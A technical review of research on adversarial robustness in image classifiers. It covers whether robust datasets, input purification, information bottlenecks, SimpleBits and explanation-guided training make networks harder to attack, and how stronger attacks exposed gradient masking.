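The new network had never trained on attacked pictures, yet it withstood almost half of the weaker attacks. The control in the third row shows that not just any adjustment of this kind would have helped. When the researchers ran the attack for up to 2,500 steps, accuracy settled at 48%.

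But the method needs a robust network to begin with, and the new network trained on the adjusted pictures is much less robust than the first. Some of the loss occurs because the adjusted pictures differ from ordinary ones. Under the weaker attack, the new network classified 62% of unseen adjusted pictures correctly, against 48% of ordinary ones. The experiment is therefore good evidence about where fragility comes from, but it doesn't provide a way to get robustness from simplicity alone.

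The features that the method removes are also useful. Ilyas and colleagues made tiny changes to pictures so that an ordinary network would assign each one to a randomly chosen class, and then labelled the pictures with those classes. Nearly all the labels look wrong to a person. A network trained on these pictures still classified 63% of ordinary test pictures correctly, so the faint patterns these changes added contain a good deal of information about a picture's class on their own.

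### What stronger attacks left of the result

In *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022) rebuilt the dataset with a robust network, then trained four kinds of network on the rebuilt data. The attacker could change each colour value of a pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. Under a 20-step gradient attack, a small convolutional network got 53% of pictures right. Under AutoAttack, it got none right, and the best of the four got 0.4%.

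They had already seen the same collapse with a method of their own. It adjusted the training images directly, without using a robust network, until a simple mathematical stand-in for a very wide network could learn from them and withstand attacks. A small convolutional network trained on the adjusted images kept 67% accuracy under the gradient attack, compared with 31% for an adversarially trained network of the same design. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy fell to 0%, while the adversarially trained network kept 26%.

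This is gradient masking, and Tsilivis and colleagues were surprised to find that training data alone could cause it. Their networks were extremely confident about nearly every picture. When a network gives the right class a probability of 0.999999999, the loss is almost flat, so its slope is a poor guide for an attack. AutoAttack is less affected by this problem. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four attacks. One follows a ratio of differences between the network's raw scores, which does not flatten out as confidence grows. Another, Square Attack, needs no gradients.

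Tsilivis and colleagues also tested data reduction on its own, using an existing algorithm that condenses a training set into a much smaller number of synthetic pictures while preserving accuracy on clean data. Models trained on the condensed sets had no robustness, even against weak gradient attacks, although one might expect such compression to discard fragile detail.

The zeros for the robust dataset slightly understate the robustness it provides, though. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also used AutoAttack, but limited the length of the change to 0.5, as Ilyas and colleagues had. Accuracy was 19%, close to the original 22%. With a limit of 4/255 on each value, it was 12%. Routine details of training mattered a lot. Without random flips and crops of the training pictures, which Tsilivis and colleagues had not used, the two figures dropped to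 8% and 4%.

The size of the attack matters too. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, so changing each by 8/255 produces a change with a total length of $0.031\times\sqrt{3072}\approx1.7$, more than three times the larger limit in the original tests. So the robust dataset seems to provide some real robustness to very small changes, but almost none to changes that adversarially trained networks often withstand.

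Li and colleagues then tested whether the features were robust or useful in networks trained without labels, for example by filling in hidden patches of a picture, with a simple classifier added afterwards. Under AutoAttack, the least robust combination of learning method and robust dataset scored 0.23%. Non-robust features were much less useful in these networks than in ordinary labelled training. With the learning method that suited them worst, they gave 31% of the accuracy that the original pictures gave, while the lowest figure for robust features was 79%. Removing non-robust features may therefore lose less of lasting value than the original experiments suggested, but it still doesn't produce a robust network.

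*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports a replication in which a network trained on a robust dataset classified 42% of pictures correctly when an attack could change each pixel value by up to 3/255, but only 2% when the limit was 8/255. An adversarially trained network got 62% right at the 8/255 limit. The replication used a 100-step gradient attack instead of the stronger AutoAttack, so even the 42% may be too high.

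The researchers tested whether the attacks exploited patterns in the data or quirks of one particular network. They trained four more copies from different random starts and showed them the altered pictures. Only a pattern in the data should mislead the copies as well. At 8/255, about nine in ten successful attacks substantially changed the copies' answers. The network had apparently learned non-robust features from a dataset that was supposed to exclude them.

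The earlier example of a hundred equally reliable features shows how this can happen. Their sum is hard to attack, but a dataset that preserves it must preserve all hundred features. Ordinary training can then produce a model that relies on just one of them, which is easy to attack. Deleting other features from the data doesn't prevent this. Crawford and colleagues conclude that a network's features depend on how the network processes its input as well as on the data. If they are right, no choice of training pictures can guarantee robustness under ordinary training.

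### Simplifying each picture before classification

An engineer can also simplify each picture just before the model classifies it. Principal component analysis, for instance, finds the directions in which a set of pictures varies most. A picture of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, but 25 numbers, one for each of 25 such directions, are enough to recognise the digit fairly well. A classifier that receives only those numbers can't respond to anything else in the picture.

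An attacker who knows about this step can put the whole change into the 25 directions that it keeps, so all of the change gets through. If an attacker who doesn't know about it spreads the change evenly over all 784 directions, only about $\sqrt{25/784}$, or 18%, of the change's length gets through.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, measured how much of the benefit remained against an informed attacker. They trained 26 small networks on digits, keeping between 9 and 784 directions in the data. The network that kept 25 was the hardest to fool, requiring a change nearly three times as large as the network that kept all 784. But almost any ordinary convolutional network was both more accurate and harder to fool than this one. Reducing the pictures to a limited number of directions before giving them to a convolutional network made it no more robust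 than the same kind of network without the reduction, so the earlier gain had depended on starting with an unusually weak design.

Carlini and Wagner also explained why attacks on digits had seemed to rely heavily on the least important directions in the data, which had made removing those directions look like a promising defense. These directions mostly correspond to pixels at the border, which are almost always black in real digits and which the attacks happened to brighten. In CIFAR-10 pictures, which have no such border, the difference between real and attacked images disappeared.

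Feature squeezing is a similar defence that reduces the number of colours or smooths each pixel with its neighbours. When attackers did not account for it, squeezing alone stopped between 84% and 100% of attacks. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, wrote an attack that simplified the picture after every step and checked whether the simplified version still fooled the network. It succeeded on every picture in each of the settings in the table below, which gives the average length of the changes it needed.

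| Pictures and simplification | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, black and white only | 1.38 | 3.86 |
| Digits, smoothed over 3 × 3 pixels | 1.38 | 1.29 |
| Digits, smoothed over 5 × 5 pixels | 1.38 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-10, eight levels per colour | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10, smoothed over 2 × 2 pixels | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Reducing the colours helped somewhat, although He and colleagues considered the attack's changes to the CIFAR-10 pictures still too small to see. The gain may also be smaller than the table suggests, since a better attack might have found smaller changes. Smoothing did not help, and the heaviest smoothing in the table made digits much easier to attack, so removing detail from a picture does not always make it safer.

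Rounding can even enlarge a change. With eight evenly spaced levels between 0 and 1, a pixel of brightness 0.20 rounds down to 0.14. If an attacker adds only 0.015, it rounds up to 0.29, so the network receives a change almost ten times as large as the one the attacker made. This happens less with digits because most of their pixels are nearly black or nearly white, far from the point where rounding switches. For the same reason, rounding worked perfectly in Nakkiran's artificial task, where every feature was exactly +1 or −1. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning (2019)*, the inventors of feature squeezing acknowledged it was not a reliable defence by itself and concentrated on using it to detect attacks.

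The same thing happened with photographs. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) tested five transformations, including JPEG compression and rounding colour to eight levels, and the best kept accuracy above 60% under strong attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reproduced these results and then defeated each defence. The attack got past rounding and JPEG by restoring the slope that rounding had hidden. It applied the real transformation when computing the network's answer, but treated the transformation as having changed nothing when choosing the next step.

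### Where input purification stands now

Newer defences of this kind, known as purification, use learned models to clean up each picture. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025) argued that learned compression could remove an attacker's changes while keeping pictures natural. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) retested the idea on ImageNet with attacks designed for each compressor. With the attacker's changes limited to 8/255, a network classified 0.24% of pictures correctly after JPEG compression and about 21% after compression by the best learned compressors.

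Two of the compressors had a setting for realism, which controls how much plausible detail they invent to replace what compression removed, such as leaf texture on a blurred tree. Turning it up raised accuracy under attack from 9% to 21% in one compressor and from 12% to 21% in the other. Räber and colleagues therefore credit realism and not compression alone. The invented texture adds no information about the original picture, so this may still count as removing information, but the result doesn't look any simpler to a person. The researchers argue that gradient masking does not explain the gain, but their attacks usually ran for only ten steps, and stronger attacks may lower the figures.

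Diffusion purification has had the most attention. This defence adds noise to the input, which hides small changes along with fine detail, then removes the noise using a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn noise into pictures. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Yuezhang and Wei, 2025) traces how estimates of the defence's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 fell. The original figure was 71%. Later studies that computed the full gradients found about 46%, and another that also controlled the randomness found 16.8%.

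Researchers still disagree about whether the last figure comes from a fair test, because it assumes an attacker who knows which random noise the defence will add. That assumption does help to separate real robustness from the difficulty of attacking a model when the noise is unpredictable.

Yuezhang and Wei found that purification moved attacked pictures further from the originals, from a distance of about 1.1 to 3.6. The usual explanation, that purification restores the original picture, is therefore wrong. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) likewise found that purifiers mostly smooth or redirect an attacker's changes and seldom reverse them.

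But with the noise held fixed, purification shrank differences between inputs. Slightly different versions of a picture started about 1.0 from their common centre and ended about 0.24 from it. The more a diffusion model shrank these differences, the more real robustness it added. Among the input defences, this is the best support for the simplification view, because Yuezhang and Wei separated real gains from masking and tied them to a measured loss of information. But their theory also indicates that the models mainly discard variation that real pictures lack and keep variation among plausible ones, so which information a defence removes matters more than how much it removes.

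*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, reports that attackers have since broken diffusion purifiers for images by passing gradients through the whole process. It found no published adaptive attack that had broken the two main diffusion purifiers for text. Given the failures with images, the text purifiers need more testing before they can be trusted.

### Limiting what the network keeps

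The information bottleneck leaves the picture intact and charges the network for what it remembers. Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ the label and $Z$ the internal code from which the network predicts the label. Training tries to maximise

$$I(Z;Y)-\beta\,I(Z;X)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards a code that reveals the label, the second penalises a code that reveals the input, and $\beta$ sets the penalty per bit. In the practical version for neural networks, the network adds random noise to its code, so storing finer distinctions incurs a larger penalty.

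The objective does not account for how easily an attacker can flip the bits it counts, so a code can be as short as possible and still be fragile. In the earlier task with one strong feature and a hundred weak ones, suppose that the code can hold only one yes-or-no answer, so it is one bit long whatever it stores. The strong feature is right 95% of the time and provides 0.71 bits of information about the label. The sign of the average of the weak features is right 99.9% of the time and provides 0.99 bits. The sign of the average therefore scores higher at every value of $\beta$, yet an attacker who shifts each feature by 0.6 almost always defeats it.

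That example doesn't prove that the method never helps, because the noise in the code may blur out small changes. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi et al., 2017) reported that networks trained this way resisted attacks better than networks trained with other forms of regularisation. *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (Korshunova et al., 2021) tested a wider range of attacks and concluded that the bottleneck alone was not a strong defence and that gradient masking had probably inflated earlier results. This reversal deserves considerable weight because Alemi, who helped develop the method, also co-wrote the later paper.

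### Simplifying pictures for the sake of understanding

The methods so far aim at robustness or efficiency, and a person may learn nothing from their output. SimpleBits, which Schirrmeister, Hooker and colleagues (2022) introduced in *When Less Is More*, removes information in order to show people what a network needs. It measures the complexity of a picture $x$ in bits per dimension:

$$\mathrm{bpd}(x)=-\frac{\log_2 p_G(x)}{d}$$

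Here $d$ is the number of values in the picture $x$, and $p_G(x)$ is the probability that an image generator $G$, trained on a large collection of small pictures, assigns to $x$. Smooth, plain pictures tend to get high probabilities and so need few bits. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so going from 3 bits per dimension to 1 would cut its total from 9,216 bits to 3,072.

During training, a second network produces a simplified version of each picture, and the classifier takes one learning step on the simplified versions. The simplifying network is then penalized for every bit it kept and for the updated classifier's errors, including those on the original pictures. If errors on the originals didn't count, the simplifying network could turn every frog into the same picture without increasing its penalty.

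Schirrmeister and colleagues tested the method on pictures with added distractions. When they placed a handwritten digit beside an item of clothing and the task was to identify only the digit, the clothing almost vanished from the simplified pictures. Random noise over a digit also disappeared, and a photograph blended with a digit left only slight traces of colour. On ordinary datasets, stronger simplification reduced accuracy, more so for CIFAR-10 than for simpler pictures such as digits. Accuracy fell much less when the researchers simplified datasets that they had already condensed to a few synthetic pictures per class.

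The main experiments include no adversarial attack and no test of whether people could predict or correct the classifier. The closest thing to such a test involved six misclassified photographs. In each case, the simplified version suggested a cause, such as black dots or the top of a tree, and the classifier gave the right answer when the researchers removed that feature from the photograph. The examples are encouraging, but six are too few to show how often the method identifies the real cause.

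There is also reason to doubt that removing information would make a classifier robust. In one test, a classifier had to tell horizontal stripes from vertical ones drawn over photographs. The simplified pictures kept only the tips of the vertical stripes, which were enough to solve the task. A classifier that relied only on those tips would be easy to understand, but an attacker could fool it by erasing them. If it used whole stripes, it would still have the rest of each stripe as evidence.

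The distraction tests also do not cover spurious features. The clothing had no connection with the label, so the simplifying network could remove it without making the label harder to predict. The redness of the sports cars would help to predict the label and take few bits to encode, so the method would probably keep it, and a person would still have to notice it in the simplified pictures.

### An experiment that would settle more

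A decisive test would measure whether the same simplification helps people understand a model and helps the model withstand adaptive attacks. SimpleBits would suit this test well because a single setting controls how much information the pictures lose. Researchers could train copies of a classifier at several settings, without adversarial training at any stage, and compare those with similar accuracy on clean pictures. As a control, they would also need to train classifiers on pictures that had lost the same number of bits through plain blurring.

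Participants would study either the simplified pictures or the originals, then predict the classifier's answers to new pictures, including some it gets wrong. The researchers would also test the same classifiers with AutoAttack and with attacks written for them. If the simplifying network were used only during training, an attacker could compute gradients directly through the classifier, which would remove one common source of gradient masking. The researchers should still check for overconfidence, since it was enough to make gradient attacks unreliable on the robust datasets.

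If SimpleBits improved both people's predictions of the classifier and its accuracy under attack, but blurring did not, that would be strong evidence that this kind of simplification improves both. If only the predictions improved, SimpleBits would help people understand the classifier but would not protect it from attack. If blurring raised accuracy under attack just as much as SimpleBits without helping anyone predict the classifier, the gain in robustness would not come from making the classifier easier to understand.

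## Does training or editing a model towards simpler explanations make it more robust?

SimpleBits changes the pictures that a classifier learns from. Researchers can instead reward the network during training for having certain kinds of explanations, such as gradients that look like real objects or saliency maps that hardly change when the input does. If the network then withstands attacks better than an ordinary one, the reward caused the improvement. But these rewards usually also make the network smoother, meaning that its output changes less abruptly as the input changes. Smoothness could protect the network whether or not anyone understands it better.

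### Penalties on gradients and saliency maps

The interpretability constraint that Ross and Doshi-Velez added to training is a penalty on the size of the gradient:

$$L(x)+\lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|^2$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. A small input change of length $\varepsilon$ can raise the loss by at most about $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x L(x)\|$, so shrinking the gradient limits this increase.

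The approximation is good only where the loss rises in nearly a straight line. Suppose the input is a single number, and at a training example the loss has a slope of 0.1 and a curvature of 10, so that the slope grows by 10 for every unit the attacker moves. A change of 0.5 then raises the loss by

$$0.1\times0.5+\tfrac12\times10\times0.5^2=0.05+1.25=1.30$$

The first-order estimate was 0.05. The penalty directly affects only the slope at the training example, but the curvature causes nearly all the damage here.

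The protection is uneven in experiments. In *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the gradient penalty and two methods that use saliency maps on eight collections of pictures, four of everyday objects and four from wildlife cameras. One of the saliency methods, DRE, trains a network to give consistent maps for data from different sources. The other, SGDrop, hides the features a network relies on most, so that it learns to use others. None of these three methods trains on attacked pictures in the usual way. The researchers' own method, EGAT, combines explanation penalties with adversarial training. The table gives the percentage of pictures that each network got right under a ten-step gradient attack, which could change each pixel value by up to 0.02 of its range, or about 5/255.

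| Pictures | Ordinary | Gradient penalty | DRE | SGDrop | EGAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 39 | 72 | 77 | 70 | 98 |
| LabelMe | 4 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 56 |
| SUN09 | 7 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 52 |
| VOC2007 | 13 | 16 | 13 | 13 | 45 |
| Camera 38 | 10 | 42 | 41 | 28 | 55 |
| Camera 43 | 16 | 9 | 18 | 10 | 48 |
| Camera 46 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 42 |
| Camera 100 | 12 | 3 | 24 | 1 | 55 |

Without adversarial training, nearly all the large gains are on Caltech101 and camera 38. Elsewhere the explanation penalties did little and sometimes did harm. The gradient penalty reduced accuracy on untouched pictures from 79% to 46% at camera 46 and from 92% to 75% at camera 100, without any useful gain in robustness at either. A better-chosen penalty strength might have avoided some of that. The ten-step attack is also not very demanding and wasn't designed to defeat these particular methods, so true robustness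 is probably lower than measured.

EGAT did far better, but it is hard to say why. Its training loss has four parts:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{class}}+0.5\,\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}+\mathcal L_{\text{guide}}+\mathcal L_{\text{mix}}$$

The first is the ordinary loss. The second penalises the network if its answer or its saliency map differs between a clean picture and an attacked version of it. The third compares the saliency map with a guide to what should matter in the picture. The fourth trains on blends of two pictures from the same class and favours saliency maps with small values.

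In earlier methods, the guide came from experts, who outlined the relevant object. EGAT uses a greyscale copy of the picture instead, on the theory that brightness and contrast follow the objects in it. For a black cat on snow, that guide directs the network's attention to the snow. The greyscale copy contains no human judgement about which features are relevant, so any robustness it adds can't come from the network learning to reason as people do.

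The main comparison also omits a network that received only standard adversarial training. It includes some related specialised methods, which did badly, but the second part of EGAT's loss could still account for most of the gain by itself. The researchers report that removing any one part worsened either robustness or explanation quality, so it is unclear whether the explanation terms improved robustness.

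EGAT also did not clearly improve the explanations, because the two scores used as substitutes for a test with people disagreed. In seven of the eight collections, deleting the parts of a picture that the map highlighted reduced the EGAT network's confidence more than the ordinary network's, which suggests that those parts were important. But in seven of the eight, showing only the highlighted parts preserved less of the EGAT network's confidence than of the ordinary network's.

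The theory offered for EGAT is mostly about smoothness. If only the background of a picture changes, by an amount $\Delta$, then

$$\|f(x')-f(x)\|\ \le\ \|\nabla_{\text{bg}}f(x)\|\,\|\Delta\|+\frac{\kappa}{2}\|\Delta\|^2$$

Here $\nabla_{\text{bg}}f$ is the part of the gradient that concerns the background, and $\kappa$ limits how fast the gradient can change between inputs. The bound is the earlier slope-and-curvature calculation in many dimensions. The researchers argue that stable explanations keep $\kappa$ small, but they treat the explanation as the gradient, while EGAT stabilises Grad-CAM maps. The bound also holds for any smooth network, including one whose explanations nobody can understand.

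### Training gradients to point towards other classes

Etmann and colleagues had warned that a penalty designed to align saliency maps with pictures would shrink gradients too. Ganz and colleagues found a way around this. Their loss is

$$L(x)+\lambda\sum_{c}\left(1-\frac{\nabla_x f_c(x)\cdot g_c(x)}{\|\nabla_x f_c(x)\|\,\|g_c(x)\|}\right)$$

where $f_c(x)$ is the network's score for class $c$ and $g_c(x)$ is the direction in which the picture should change to look more like that class. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. Halving the gradient doesn't alter the angle, so the network gains nothing from merely having smaller gradients. Training uses no attacked pictures.

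Suitable directions are hard to find. The crudest method picks one training picture of each class at random and subtracts the current picture from it. If the current picture shows a dog, the direction for "frog" is the change that would turn it into the chosen frog picture. A second method uses the average of all the frog pictures, and a third uses the frog picture most similar to the current one from a limited sample.

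The most elaborate method takes the directions from diffusion models. Such a model estimates how to change a noisy picture to make it more plausible, either in general or as a picture of a given class. Bayes' rule gives the direction that makes the class itself more probable as the difference between these two estimates:

$$\nabla_x\log p(c\mid x)=\nabla_x\log p(x\mid c)-\nabla_x\log p(x)$$

The researchers used a medium level of noise. With too little noise, the two estimates are almost identical and people can't interpret the difference between them. With too much, the result has little to do with the picture.

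They tested the networks with AutoAttack. The table gives results for ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10.

| Training | No attack | Change of length 0.5 | Each value changed by 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| Directions from one picture per class | 79% | 47% | 14% |
| Directions from class averages | 81% | 47% | 11% |
| Directions from diffusion models | 79% | 55% | 24% |
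| Adversarial, limit on length | 87% | 61% | 20% |
| Adversarial, limit on each value | 82% | 57% | 38% |

This is by far the best evidence that training a network's explanations can make it robust without adversarial training. The network went from no robustness to nearly as much as adversarial training provides against changes of length 0.5, and increasing $\lambda$ made the gradients more recognisable and the network more robust. AutoAttack isn't strictly an adaptive attack, since it wasn't designed for this defence, but one of its four attacks needs no gradients, which makes gradient masking a less likely explanation for the robustness.

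In some settings the method beat adversarial training. On STL, a dataset with only 5,000 training pictures, directions from class averages gave 59% accuracy under attacks of length 0.5, and directions from diffusion models gave 66%, compared with 46% for adversarial training. Vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches, are hard to train adversarially from scratch on a small dataset. With them, the diffusion directions gave 61%, compared with 43% for adversarial training, but the simpler directions gave only 14% to 15%. Part of the method's advantage may therefore come from what the diffusion model learned about pictures, though that can't explain why class averages also beat adversarial training on STL.

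The method also worked better against some attacks stronger than those used in adversarial training. When the permitted length doubled to 1, the network with diffusion directions got 30% right, while the one trained against attacks of length 0.5 got 19%. But against changes of 16/255 to every value, the network with diffusion directions got 2%, while the better of the two adversarially trained networks got 8%.

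When Ganz and colleagues added their loss to adversarial training, the gain was modest. Accuracy under attacks of length 0.5 rose from 60.8% to 61.7%. With TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs for clean and attacked pictures, accuracy rose from 43.5% to 45.8% against the type of attack used in training, and from 57.4% to 62.7% against the other type. So the effects of their loss and adversarial training overlap a great deal, though not completely.

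### Whether people need to recognise the direction

A simple calculation suggests that the gain comes from geometry. Take a linear classifier and two examples, $a$ and $b$, on opposite sides of its decision boundary. If $\theta$ is the angle between the classifier's gradient and the direct route from $a$ to $b$, the distances from the two examples to the boundary add up to

$$\|b-a\|\cos\theta$$

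In the earlier case of a tilted boundary, the examples were 2 apart and the cosine was about 0.1, so each was about 0.1 from the boundary. Making the gradient point straight at the other class raises the cosine to 1 and moves the boundary ten times as far away. For a linear classifier, training the gradient to point towards the other class therefore directly trains for robustness. It is also the opposite of what Gao and colleagues called feature compression.

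This calculation doesn't depend on whether people can recognise the pictures. If we shuffled the pixels of every CIFAR-10 picture in the same way, in both the training and the test set, people could no longer tell a frog from a truck. But a network that connects every pixel to every unit in its first layer would, on average, be just as robust after training, because the pictures would be exactly as far apart as before and the class averages would be the same apart from the shuffle. Its gradients would point towards shuffled frogs, which look like noise to people.

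The argument doesn't carry over exactly to convolutional networks, which are built on the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together. Still, on CIFAR-10, a single arbitrary picture per class worked about as well as the class average, even though most of the detail in one frog picture has nothing to do with frogs in general. Directions based on single pictures are therefore a poor model of what a person would consider relevant.

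Ganz and colleagues also tested a small network on invented two-dimensional data. Ordinary training gave perfect accuracy, but the boundary ran close to the data and accuracy fell to zero under a simple attack. Training with directions from nearest neighbours moved the boundary away from the data and raised accuracy under attack to 75.5%. In this experiment, as the researchers point out, a "human-like" gradient means one that follows the data. They judged the gradients of their image networks by eye and didn't test whether people could predict or correct the networks.

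### Explanations that stay the same under attack

Another approach is to train a network so that an attacker can't change its saliency maps. *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* proves that this can guarantee correct answers for maps whose values add up to the network's score for a class. Class activation maps, which show how much each region of the picture contributes to the score, are one example.

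Suppose a network gives a picture of a monkey a score of 5 for "monkey" and 1 for "fish". To make the network answer "fish", an attacker has to close the gap of 4, by lowering one score, raising the other or both. Since the values in each map add up to the score, the values in the two maps must change by at least 4 in total. In general, if $I(x,c)$ is the map for class $c$, and an attack turns the picture $x$ into $x'$ and the answer from $y$ to $y'$, then

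$$\tfrac12\Big(\|I(x,y)-I(x',y)\|_1+\|I(x,y')-I(x',y')\|_1\Big)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\big(f_y(x)-f_{y'}(x)\big)$$

If training keeps the left side below the right side for every permitted change, no attack can succeed.

The proof is correct, but it works because these maps contain the scores, so preventing the maps from changing also fixes the answer. Shuffling the pixels of every map in the same way would make the maps unreadable, but the inequality would still hold.

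The proof also shows why both maps matter. If training keeps only the monkey map stable, an attacker can leave the monkey score at 5 and raise the fish score to 5.1. Experiments on handwritten digits support this. With each pixel changed by up to 0.3, a network trained to keep only the correct class's map stable got 12.5% right. Adding the other classes' maps, weighted by the probability the network assigned to each class, raised this to 79%. Standard adversarial training reached 89%. When the attacker could change each pixel by 0.4, more than either method was trained for, adversarial training fell to zero and the method with maps for all classes got 14%. A variant that computed the maps on pictures altered to cause misclassification got 38.5%.

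On CIFAR-10, with changes of 8/255, the two versions of the method got 27% and 29%, compared with 17% for adversarial training. That baseline was unusually weak, since Ganz and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18 got 38% under the stronger AutoAttack. The earlier work also used only 200 test pictures and a 200-step gradient attack. Its researchers checked for masking and found that larger attacks and more steps reduced accuracy, as expected without masking.

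These gains don't show that the method works without adversarial training, because it is effectively a form of adversarial training. At each step, it searches for the change to the picture that most disturbs the maps, or most raises the loss. It then penalises the disturbance to the maps rather than the misclassification of attacked pictures.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, found that stable maps and correct answers could come apart. They added this term to adversarial training:

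$$\lambda\,\|I(x+\zeta)-I(x)\|^2$$

where $\zeta$ is random noise. A positive $\lambda$ discourages changes in the map, and a negative one encourages them. The researchers then attacked the maps, altering one picture to make its map resemble the map of another, and scored each network by how different the two maps remained.

For a ResNet-18 trained on handwritten digits, this score was about 140 times as high with the negative $\lambda$ as with the positive one, but accuracy under an ordinary attack hardly changed, at 94% and 92%. On CIFAR-10, the score varied more than fourfold, while accuracy under attack stayed between 29% and 30%. Most combinations of network and dataset showed a similar pattern.

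Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, was an exception, with differences of more than ten percentage points in accuracy under attack. But those figures can't all be right, because one adversarially trained network's reported accuracy was 63% on unaltered pictures and 74% on attacked ones. An attacker can always leave a picture unchanged, so accuracy under the worst attack can't be higher than accuracy without one.

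The score for stable maps has a problem too, because a high score may only mean that the two maps were very different before the attack began. Oddly, discouraging changes in the maps made them score as less robust. The researchers suspect that the gap between the maps at the start explains most of their result. On CIFAR-10, the attack on ResNet-18 closed 32% of that gap after plain adversarial training, 33% when changes were discouraged (positive $\lambda$) and 48% when they were encouraged (negative $\lambda$). By this measure, encouraging the maps to change did make them easier to manipulate.

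The same correction also weakens the reported link in the other direction. As the strength of TRADES increased, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 rose from zero to 35%, and the map stability score almost doubled. But the attacks on the maps closed 40% of the gap at the lowest strength and 38% at the highest.

None of this contradicts the proof about monkeys and fish. Chen, Huang and colleagues penalised changes in the explanation maps caused by random noise, which are usually much milder than the worst change an attacker can find, and most of their experiments used maps whose values need not add up to the score. An engineer can therefore make a network's explanations more stable without making its answers more robust. Whether the answers also become more robust depends on which maps the training keeps stable and which changes to the input it keeps them stable against.

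### Removing features that people reject

People can use their knowledge more directly by telling a network which parts of a picture to ignore. This is the second step in the argument that readable models are easier to repair, where someone who has noticed a spurious feature has to remove it. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) compares ways of removing such features. For each training picture, a mask $m$ marks the irrelevant pixels, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray.

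The established method penalises the network for treating those pixels as important:

$$L(x)+\lambda\,\|m\odot s(x)\|^2$$

where $s(x)$ is a saliency map and $\odot$ multiplies the two pixel by pixel. In the simplest version, the map is the gradient. The trouble is that the penalty applies only at the training pictures. The curve $3t^2-2t^3$ rises from 0 to 1 as $t$ goes from 0 to 1, yet its slope is zero at both ends. A network whose output followed this curve could have training examples at $t=0$ and $t=1$, pay no penalty at all, and still depend entirely on $t$.

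Heo and colleagues proved a version of this for a standard statistical model of smooth functions and observed it in a small network. With the gradient penalty alone, the network ignored the irrelevant number at every training point, but its boundary curved between those points. The boundary straightened only when they also penalised large weights heavily, which smooths the whole network and may make it worse at its real task.

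Their alternative treats the mask as the region an attacker may change:

$$L(x)+\alpha\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\kappa}L\big(x+\delta\odot m\big)$$

This is adversarial training restricted to the pixels a person has rejected. They compared it with the gradient penalty on three datasets, measuring each network's accuracy on the group of pictures it handled worst.

| Training | Digits with decoys | Plant leaves | Skin lesions |
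|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty on marked pixels | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Random noise on marked pixels | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| Worst-case changes to marked pixels | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Worst-case changes and gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |

In the first dataset, half of each training picture was a decoy whose colour revealed the digit, but in the test pictures the decoy indicated a wrong digit. In the second, networks had used the nutrient solution behind a leaf to judge whether the leaf was diseased. In the third, half the harmless skin lesions appeared beside a coloured patch.

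Without adversarial training, the gradient penalty improved robustness to distribution shift, which shows that people's judgements about features can make a network more reliable. Training against worst-case changes generally helped more, and on the digits, combining the two methods worked far better than using either alone.

Heo and colleagues investigated why, using a variant of the worst-case method that calculates guaranteed limits on the network's output. Training with the gradient penalty made the network almost insensitive to the decoy, but also insensitive to the digit. Its gradient on the decoy was still about a quarter as large as its gradient on the digit. With the worst-case variant, the gradient on the decoy was much larger than with the gradient penalty, but only a twentieth as large as the gradient on the digit. So the gradient penalty had mostly made the network flatter everywhere,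 which is direct evidence that smoothing accounts for part of the effect of such penalties.

Random noise is a poor substitute for worst-case changes if there are many irrelevant features. Heo and colleagues calculated what happens when a linear model can predict a number $y$ from $D$ irrelevant features, each exactly equal to $y$, or from one relevant feature, equal to $y$ plus noise with variance $1/K$. Training with random noise on the irrelevant features gives the relevant one a weight of

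$$\frac{K}{K+D}$$

With $K=10$, that is 50% with 10 irrelevant features and 1% with 990. Half of the pixels in a decoy picture are irrelevant, and each of these reveals the label.

The worst-case method on its own uses only the mask, not a saliency map, so the gain in robustness comes from a person's knowledge that the patch or the background is irrelevant. Someone may learn this from an explanation, but in these experiments the spurious features were already known, and the masks marked them. LIME, which *Explainability-Guided Defense* relies on, can indicate that a patch influences the answer, but someone still has to decide whether it should.

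The tests covered only the features that the masks marked. A network trained to ignore the patch beside a lesion might still change its diagnosis when the lesion is faintly altered, and Heo and colleagues didn't attack the lesion. The leaf test also favoured the methods it compared, because the researchers replaced the background with a uniform colour instead of photographing leaves outside the laboratory.

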